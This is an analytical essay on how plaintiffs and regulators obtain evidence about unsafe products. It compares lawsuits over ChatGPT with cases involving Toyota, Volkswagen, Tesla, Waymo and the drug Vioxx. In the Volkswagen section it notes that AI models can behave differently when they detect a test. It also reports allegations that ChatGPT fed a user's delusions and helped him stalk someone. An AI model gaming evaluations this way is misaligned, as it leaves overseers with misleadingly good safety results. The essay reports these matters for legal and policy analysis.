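OpenAI publishes its rules for how ChatGPT should behave, which it has called the Model Spec since May 2024. The 2022 version required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that version with instructions to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources where appropriate, and not "change or quit the conversation". According to Edelson PC, in February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

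The family alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. The published rules show what changed but not why. Someone at OpenAI could have sincerely believed that a flat refusal was a cruel way to answer a suicidal teenager. Any messages in which staff discussed the new wording would be much better evidence of the motive, but they are inside the company.

The lawyers also cite GPT-4o's scores in the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published four months after Adam died. When testers asked for self-harm instructions in a single message, GPT-4o handled every request correctly. In longer conversations, its score fell to 73.5 percent. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single messages. They may be right, but scores published in 2025 don't show which tests the company ran in spring 2024.

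This evidence also counts against the argument that outsiders can't find out what they need. If a model fails 26.5 percent of test conversations, a tester who tried ten similar ones would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Outsiders could have tried this as soon as GPT-4o came out, although they might not have thought of the right conversations. The high failure rate also helps the family argue that OpenAI should have found the problem itself.

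On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had learned over time that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The lawyers say OpenAI may have discovered the weakness before launch and released GPT-4o anyway, or may have discovered it in the months that followed. A dated test report could show which is true. If OpenAI knew before launch, the release itself was irresponsible. If it found out later, the family would have to show that OpenAI should have tested long conversations before launch, or that it did too little once it knew.

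### The week of safety testing

The allegation most relevant to the release came from journalists and OpenAI staff. Edelson PC alleges that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, one day before Google planned to present a new model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. The lawyers cite only "reports" for the one-week figure. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

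They quote an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. The team that assesses catastrophic risks later admitted that testing had been "squeezed". William Saunders, a former research engineer at OpenAI, described a pattern of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because staff had to meet a shipping date.

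The family would have learned little from public announcements except that OpenAI launched a day before its rival. They learned about the decision because people inside the company talked. Some information about the release therefore reached the public without a lawsuit, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But families harmed by a developer whose employees keep quiet could not make such an allegation.

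These accounts are also much weaker as proof than the chats. A remark to a reporter can support an allegation in a complaint, but at trial the family would normally need the employee's testimony or the company's documents. The team that did the "squeezed" testing looks for catastrophic risks, and it might not have tested how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager. Even if OpenAI cut that testing to a week, the family would have to show that a longer review would have caught the problem that harmed Adam. To show this, they would need the original test plan and a list of what the company dropped.

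The complaint shows in other ways how much the family doesn't know. Its defendants include up to ten employees and ten investors whom the Raines accuse of pushing for the early launch but can't name. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024, but they do so "on information and belief", which means they believe it but can't yet prove it.

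### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without the necessary context. It said its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

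One such fact, from the family's own complaint, is that Adam told ChatGPT he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can argue that his illness began long before he used its product. His parents can reply that ChatGPT made it worse, which may be enough under California's "substantial factor" test.

Both sides have the chats, so missing evidence isn't the main difficulty in this part of the case. Jurors could read the same conversations and still disagree about what caused Adam's death. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, so that only the court and the parties could read them. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

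### Thirty-three suits before one judge

California can bring similar suits from different counties before one judge through a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate suits against OpenAI this way. According to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), began with twelve suits: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda.

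The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the suits involved the same defendants and the same version of the product. They expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each suit, and they expected to examine terabytes of data and question many witnesses. With coordination, one request for GPT-4o's test records can serve every plaintiff, which spreads the cost of obtaining evidence. But each plaintiff still has to show how ChatGPT harmed a particular person. Of the seven suits whose plaintiffs petitioned for coordination, four concern someone who died and three concern a living user.

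OpenAI supported coordination, which also spares it from answering the same demands twelve times. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits. One disadvantage for them was that the judge's order paused all twelve suits until a new judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file a motion to make the other side hand over evidence. The lawyers still had to negotiate over answers they considered incomplete, but the Raines, who had sued months before most of the others, couldn't ask a judge to settle those disputes.

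The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, nearly a year after the Raines first sued. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against duplicating work and expense. Microsoft is now also a defendant.

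By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial appears to have taken place, and the two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If the court decides it is a service, the plaintiffs will probably have to rely on negligence, which would make them depend even more on OpenAI's internal records.

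The suit in that report concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family say investigators began examining his devices and gave the family no information for three months, so it can be hard for families to get even a user's own records. Mathias died a year after Adam Raine. If later suits such as this one involve newer versions of ChatGPT, the test records for GPT-4o will be less useful to those families.

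California can coordinate only the cases in its own courts. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found the state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims. The parties may therefore have to dispute much of the same evidence in both state and federal court.

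Nobody sued in the worked example with poor evidence, but at least 33 plaintiffs have sued over ChatGPT. Many of them probably have better evidence than the victims in the example, because a saved conversation can show what ChatGPT told the user. A death can also lead to much larger damages than the $2 million in the example, and coordination lowers each plaintiff's costs. The suits are therefore good evidence that people can start a case without a developer's files. It is still unknown whether they can win one, and a count of lawsuits leaves out people who didn't sue because they had lost the chats or never knew about them.

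### The "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag

A woman who sued OpenAI as Jane Doe in April 2026 had less evidence to start with, because the conversations with ChatGPT were her ex-boyfriend's. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that, while delusional, he used GPT-4o to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to people she knew. It also alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and helped him stalk her.

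According to Doe, an automated safety system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. The next day, an OpenAI employee reviewed the account and decided the deactivation was a mistake. Doe says some of his conversations named people he was targeting, including her, and that OpenAI restored his access without warning any of them. She reported him to the company in November. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing about his account.

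Her lawyers write that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed that this flag existed, and that it appears in none of the company's system cards, policies or safety documents. A reader of those documents therefore couldn't have known to ask how often the system flagged accounts in this category, or how often staff overruled it.

The lawyers also argue that the flag's existence strongly suggests that such content is a widespread problem on ChatGPT. That doesn't follow, because a careful developer would want a detector for mass-casualty weapons even if only a handful of users ever asked about them. OpenAI might also have a good reason to keep quiet about how a detector works, though that reason applies less to whether it has one. Only the company's counts of flagged and restored accounts could show how common the problem is.

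Doe had no direct access to the chats, so Edelson PC relied on reports the man sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, emails with OpenAI on which he had copied her, and changes in his behaviour. If he hadn't copied her on those emails, she might never have learned of the flag.

Doe quickly got much better evidence. She sued on 9 April, and on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he also ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's account of her report in November.

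Of all the facts in these cases, Kahn's order most clearly counts against the argument. Doe, who lacked the logs, obtained an order for them within days, while the news publishers had to fight over ChatGPT's logs for well over a year. But Doe was asking for one identified man's conversations, and she told the court she was in immediate danger. A family asking for two years of test records and staff messages can't expect a judge to act so fast. The chats could show what ChatGPT told him, but not why an employee had restored his account.

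OpenAI's knowledge of a user is also in dispute in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI will find it harder to use that defence against Doe if she can prove that its system flagged her stalker and an employee then read his chats. An internal record that someone noticed a dangerous user can decide such a case, but the plaintiff often cannot tell whether one exists.

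### A settlement before trial

An earlier case against another chatbot company reached a settlement. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. In October 2024 she sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. In their petition to San Francisco Superior Court, her lawyers, who also represent many of the ChatGPT plaintiffs, called her case the first wrongful death suit in the country against an AI company.

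In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Garcia did not have to prove what the company had tested or known.

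The companies settled with her in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and there was no trial to show the public what safety tests the company had run before it let teenagers use the app. Families who sue later can cite Conway's legal reasoning but no findings about the company's conduct.

A settlement can still give a developer a reason to be more careful, because the developer usually has to pay. The case therefore weakens the claim that missing information lets developers escape accountability altogether. But a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement doesn't show that its release was irresponsible. And without knowing the amount, outsiders can't tell whether the payment came close to covering the harm the company was accused of causing.

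### Suing over safety claims

State governments have tried a different approach. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

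A state can begin such a case by comparing what OpenAI told parents and customers with what its products do, both of which outsiders can see. The attorneys general point to the company's age ratings for its app, its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and safeguards that users can easily get around. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. To show that a statement was misleading, they generally don't have to prove that OpenAI could have built a safer model, which is the part of a design-defect claim that depends most on the developer's files.

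The states may still need some inside evidence. "Safe" is a vague word, and OpenAI can argue that no reasonable parent takes it to mean that nothing will ever go wrong. The states' case would be much stronger with a test report that contradicted a public statement made the same week. They also allege that OpenAI should have known about the dangers, relying partly on whistleblowers, as the Raines do. Attorneys general have an advantage over a family, since they can often subpoena documents before they sue.

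Under this approach, a developer that says little about safety gives a state few statements to challenge. If these suits succeed, cautious lawyers may therefore advise developers to publish less, or to replace specific claims with ones too vague to disprove. Some of the states' other claims don't have this problem. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how the company tests its autonomous agents.

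### What came out in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Evidence about a release sometimes emerges in a lawsuit that isn't about an injury. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company because he believed it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The 2026 trial brought out evidence that a version of GPT-4 had gone to users in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it.

A model reached the public before the people responsible for checking it had finished their work. An injured person needs to know facts like this but usually can't find them out. This one came out several years after the release, at a trial between one of the world's richest people and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. By then, customers could no longer use the information to decide whether to try that version.

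The evidence is about an earlier model, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped a review of GPT-4o, or that a review in India would have found anything wrong. But the Raines' lawyers can use it to question OpenAI's witnesses under oath about when the board reviewed GPT-4o and what information it had at the time.

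## Cars: what investigators and injured people can examine

The families suing OpenAI have their relatives' chats, but only OpenAI has the model that wrote the replies. Someone hurt in a car crash can usually have an expert examine the car itself, though proving what went wrong may still take a lot of money and some luck.

### What a crash leaves behind

If someone has kept the wreck, an engineer can examine it years later for a snapped brake line or a floor mat jammed against the accelerator. The road may have skid marks. Nearly all new US cars also have an event data recorder, which saves data from the last few seconds before a crash, including the car's speed and whether the driver was braking. In 2011 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was considering a rule to require recorders in all passenger cars, according to a press release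 that The Auto Channel (2012) reprinted. NHTSA dropped the plan in 2019, by which time carmakers were installing recorders in almost every new car anyway.

An expert can also buy another car of the same model and year, then take it apart or crash it. She can buy a rival manufacturer's car to see whether a safer design existed.

US carmakers must also tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of finding it, then recall the cars and fix them for free. NHTSA can demand documents, and it can order a recall if the company refuses to do one. Under the TREAD Act of 2000, carmakers also send NHTSA quarterly figures on warranty claims and other signs of trouble. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) points out that the warranty figures are limited because a car drops out of them when its warranty ends, often after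 three years.

Companies don't always report on time. The US government fined Toyota nearly $16.4 million for telling NHTSA too late about accelerator pedals that could stick or catch on floor mats, according to Edmunds. The fine was small for one of the world's largest carmakers.

### Reading Toyota's engine software

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car kept accelerating and the brakes would not stop it. She pulled the parking brake, and one rear tire left a 150-foot skid mark before the car hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, describes the crash and the trial that followed. The car's recorder was no help because that model stored no data from before a crash.

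NASA counted 9,698 complaints to NHTSA between 2000 and 2010 about cars speeding up by themselves, of which 3,054 were about Toyotas. One suspected cause was Toyota's electronic throttle, in which a computer reads the position of the accelerator pedal and controls how much air enters the engine. NHTSA, whose defects office had no software engineers, asked NASA to examine the throttle.

NASA's engineers had access to the design, the source code and six cars from owners who had complained. They studied more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way for the software to open the throttle wide by itself, though they did find faults that could open it slightly. They warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful, saying that "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration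 in Toyotas, according to IEEE Spectrum.

People suing Toyota then hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software built into machines. His team also read the code and reached a different conclusion. The Camry's engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks, at the same time. One of them, which the court called Task X to keep its real name secret, controlled the throttle and also ran many of the fail-safes, the routines that should cut the power when something goes wrong. Barr explained in his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop Task X. The throttle could then stay open, and the fail-safes inside Task X would stop too. In one test with the cruise control set at 68 miles an hour, the car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

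Barr's team had more time than NASA and looked at more of the code. According to Barr, NASA had also relied on wrong or incomplete information about the 2005 Camry:

| Part of the system | NASA's information | What Barr found |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of critical data | Always kept | Missing for some data, including the throttle command |
| Hardware protection against memory errors | Present | Absent |
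| Peak use of one reserved area of memory | 41% | 94% |
| Code for the chip that monitors the main computer | Not provided | The chip could miss failures of the main computer |

NASA described its access as unrestricted, yet it relied on information from Toyota. METR similarly reviewed Anthropic's risk report using only Anthropic's account. An outside reviewer needs permission to see a company's files and time to check its answers.

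The plaintiffs could also compare Toyota's work with the car industry's published rules for writing safe software. Barr counted 81,514 violations of those rules in the Camry's code. Toyota's own documents helped too, including one from 2007 in which a Toyota programmer called the engine software "spaghetti-like". An injured person suing over an AI model would have more trouble finding a standard to cite, because experts haven't agreed on how to assess the largest risks.

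In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million for each of the two victims and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) notes that this was the first jury to hear about the software defects. Toyota had won or settled the earlier cases.

Barr could not prove exactly what had happened in Bookout's car, because restarting the engine erased any trace of a software failure. He could say only that the death of Task X was more likely than the other explanations. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. The skid marks suggested Bookout had been braking, and her lawyer thought the verdict rested partly on them. A court that required her to identify the specific defect, as the Texas court did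 in Ledesma's case, might have ruled against her.

Another software engineer, David Cummings, later objected that this explanation required several improbable failures to happen together, and that being theoretically possible did not make it likely. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, published a reply, which prompted the discussion in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (Jones, 2017). So experts could disagree about the cause even with the code, the car and the skid marks.

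The review was also very expensive. Seven engineers worked in a secure room in Maryland, where guards made sure that nobody took paper in or out or wore a watch or a belt. They had the code for about 18 months, and Barr's report ran to more than 800 pages. Working full time, they would have put in about 21,000 hours. If they worked a third of that at $300 an hour (both figures are invented), the review would have cost about $2.1 million, or 70 percent of what the jury awarded.

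Bookout and Schwarz's family could not sensibly have paid that much for their case alone. But the same work also led to a settlement of about a billion dollars over owners' financial losses, and Barr understood that about 500 injury cases were still pending. The hypothetical $2.1 million comes to $4,200 per case if split among those 500, and would come to about $64,000 per case if split among the 33 coordinated suits over ChatGPT.

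Skid marks and readable code did the most to make claims about cars easier to prove. A saved chat can show what happened, as skid marks do, but the code has only a partial equivalent. Engineers can read the ordinary software around a model, such as its filters, if a court lets them, though courts mostly refused to allow this for the DNA program TrueAllele. They can't read a model's weights in the same way, and they may not be able to run the version that did the harm.

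### Measuring Volkswagens on the road

The Volkswagen case began with road tests, without a lawsuit or an examination of the company's software. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The engineers connected a portable analyser in each car to the exhaust pipe and drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The study reportedly cost well under $100,000.

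Thompson, Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had passed the standard laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit except on some uphill rural roads.

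Volkswagen's software turned a car's pollution controls up during laboratory tests and down on the road. It detected a test from clues such as the steering wheel hardly moving while the car's wheels turned on rollers.

The engineers could show that the cars polluted too much, but not why. When regulators asked, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled about half a million cars in December 2014 and changed their software, but California's air regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, and its first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the US. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the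 software used to cheat. It agreed to a US civil settlement worth up to $14.7 billion in 2016 and to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in 2017.

The proof was cheap because anyone could get hold of an ordinary car, drive it normally and compare the result with a number set by law. With query access, outsiders can test a chatbot in much the same way, and for even less money. Three differences make their results weaker evidence:

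- **There is no legal limit.** A Jetta that emits 35 times the permitted amount has plainly broken the rules. No law states how many dangerous answers per million conversations are too many.
- **The product changes.** The Jetta that the engineers tested had the same engine and software as thousands already on the road. A chatbot may have changed since the injury.
- **Ordinary use is harder to imitate.** Driving to Seattle is ordinary use of a car. A tester who wants to imitate a suicidal teenager's months of conversation has to guess what the teenager would write.

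AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own models. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. Test results would be misleadingly good in both cases, but an injured person could not use the model's behaviour alone as evidence of fraud.

Car regulation had also failed for years before the study. Volkswagen had sold these diesels in the United States since the 2009 model year, and they passed the official test every time. The engineers found the problem because a nonprofit happened to pay for a different kind of test.

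### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee looked away to find a phone he had dropped. His car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

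The Tesla immediately sent the company a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected before the crash. It then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard for Teslas at the time. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months later. A technician there told him that the data was corrupted. For years afterwards, the plaintiffs tried to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it didn't have it.

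In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but a hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a copy of the computer's memory instead, and within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its own servers all along.

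Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought it had acted deliberately. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

Both sides used the snapshot at trial. It showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the SUV. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee. Tesla argued that he would have had time to stop if he had been watching the road.

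In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It awarded $329 million, of which $129 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. Tesla owed 33 percent of the compensation, or $42.6 million, and all of the punitive damages, a total of about $243 million (Gadget Review, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*).

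That is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the economists' rule of dividing the harm by the chance of paying, this amount would be right for a company that pays for about one in six of the injuries it causes. The jury was punishing misconduct rather than applying this rule. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

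Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Jenkins (2026), in *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) case page, whose latest entry is dated 9 July, lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

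The appeal is partly about what a safer design would have been. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check the driver's attention, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. Under Florida law, a design is judged by what was possible when the company made the product. Both sides can look up what other cars had in 2019. It would be harder to establish which safeguards AI developers were using on a given date.

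The plaintiffs got their evidence because a second copy of the data existed on a computer that Tesla did not control. A person with a saved chat also has a useful second copy, but unlike the snapshot, which recorded what the car had detected, the chat doesn't record what the developer's safety systems detected. The closest equivalent is a record like the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag in Jane Doe's case, which stays on the developer's servers. If the developer says it can't find such a record, a hacker has no other copy to recover it from.

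Carmakers may be narrowing this gap by making crash data harder for outsiders to get. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its control over the data, and that he couldn't extract it from a similar crash today. The case could also easily have ended with nothing made public. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said they turned down a lot of money because Tesla wanted a confidential settlement.

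Crash data can also clear a company. In another case, federal investigators found that a driver who hit a house in Texas, killing a woman inside, had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). An AI developer with a good safety record could likewise benefit from data that outsiders trust.

### Waymo and the rules for driverless cars

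Alphabet's Waymo sells rides in cars driven by an AI system, so the cars come under road-safety rules that don't apply to chatbots.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On Highway 280, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

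The DMV imposed the restriction by changing Waymo's permits, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides that year. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

The DMV could act on what the cars had done in public, without waiting for an injury, finding the fault in the software or proving that Waymo had been careless. Even so, it was slow to solve the problem. It had already seen Waymo take corrective action over construction zones, but the cars kept driving into them. Chatbot conversations, by contrast, are private, so no passer-by can film one going wrong, and California has no operating permit for chatbots that it could restrict.

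Waymo has also issued safety recalls. A company that recalls a car has to file a public report with NHTSA describing the defect and how the company learned of it. An injured person can quote that report in a complaint before discovery begins. When OpenAI withdrew the overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, no law required it to file a similar report, so the public learned only what OpenAI chose to explain.

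Waymo publishes injury figures too. Its own analyses have found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, though Waymo has to decide which drivers are comparable. Outsiders can check part of this work because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and publishes much of the data.

The finding is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers. But it provides little evidence about whether the company tested its software carefully enough around construction zones before letting it onto freeways. An incident in which nobody was hurt doesn't count as an injury crash, even if someone came close to being hurt.

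A chatbot developer could publish a similar rate, such as dangerous answers per million medical conversations, but outsiders would find it much harder to check. An injury crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may fall ill at home without telling anyone where the advice came from.

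## Medicines and tobacco: who holds the test results

A chemist can't find most of a medicine's side effects by examining the pill, whereas an engineer can often tell what went wrong with a car by examining the wreck. Discovering that a drug raises the risk of a heart attack usually takes a trial on thousands of people, and the company that wants to sell the drug usually runs that trial. US law therefore requires drug companies to show their results to a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before they can sell a new medicine.

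### What the FDA sees and what the public can read

A company tests a new drug on animals first, then tells the FDA how it plans to test it on people. The first trials typically involve 20 to 80 people, and the last ones several hundred to about 3,000. The company must register most trials after the first phase on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, so it can't easily deny later that a disappointing trial took place.

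When the trials are finished, the company applies for approval. The FDA's *Step 4* states that the application must contain reports on all studies, with their data and analyses. A team of doctors, statisticians and other specialists then has 6 to 10 months to decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use. No drug is free of side effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

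The reviewers depend on the company's data but check some of it. Inspectors visit trial sites and compare what doctors there reported to the company with patients' medical records and lab results. The FDA also inspects the factory, because a drug made in bulk can differ from the batch the company tested. If the FDA approves the drug, it works with the company on the label, which tells doctors the drug's uses and risks. Once the drug is on sale, the company must send the FDA the reports of side effects it receives.

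The public can read only part of this:

| Stage | What the FDA sees | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Plans and full results | Registrations and summary results, often late |
| Application | Every study, with its data | Usually nothing from the FDA before its decision |
| Inspections | Factory and trial-site records | Mainly warning letters about serious problems |
| Approval | The whole file | The label and the FDA's reviews |
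| Refusal | The whole file | Sometimes the letter explaining the refusal |
| After sale | Side-effect reports and the company's regular safety reviews | A database of side-effect reports; the reviews only on request |

*Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) describes how these rules work in practice. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies and researchers posted results late for 41 percent of the trials covered by the reporting law. The FDA sent only 57 preliminary warnings about missing results between 2013 and April 2021, though 90 percent of the recipients then supplied the results, typically within three weeks. It has released the detailed report of a pivotal trial for only one drug, in a pilot that it ended in 2020. The European regulator released trial data on 147 products between 2015 and April 2021, so a regulator can publish much more than the FDA does.

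Companies seldom disclose all the reasons the FDA refused their drugs. *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026) cites an internal FDA analysis from 2015, which found that companies announcing a refusal left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. Investors and patients knew that the FDA had turned these drugs down and had good reason to suspect serious problems, but their suspicion didn't make the companies disclose the concerns they had left out.

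In 2025 the FDA began publishing its refusal letters and promised to release new ones promptly. According to Fierce Biotech (2026), it stopped in April 2026, after a law firm challenged the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and published 14 more in July. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused again by November. Some letters still reach the public. For example, Hobbs (2026) draws lessons in *Watchdog Wednesday* from two that companies received in November.

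Anyone can search the side-effect reports, and the FDA now updates them daily. But Applied Clinical Trials (2025) warns that some are inaccurate and that much of the reporting is voluntary. The reports work best for detecting unusual injuries. If several healthy young people suffer liver failure soon after starting the same drug, someone will probably notice. But if a drug doubles the risk of heart attacks in 65-year-olds, each case looks like the many heart attacks that people that age have anyway.

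### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older painkillers, so its VIGOR trial compared the drug with one of them, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems, but the patients who took it had more heart attacks.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000. Five years later its editors announced that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, give the figures with and without them. The relative risk is the rate on Vioxx divided by the rate on naproxen:

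| | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| With the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| The same patients, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

The three cases made a bad result somewhat worse. They mattered more for patients with no medical reason to take aspirin for their hearts, because the article had distinguished their risk from that of other patients. The editors now called that distinction misleading.

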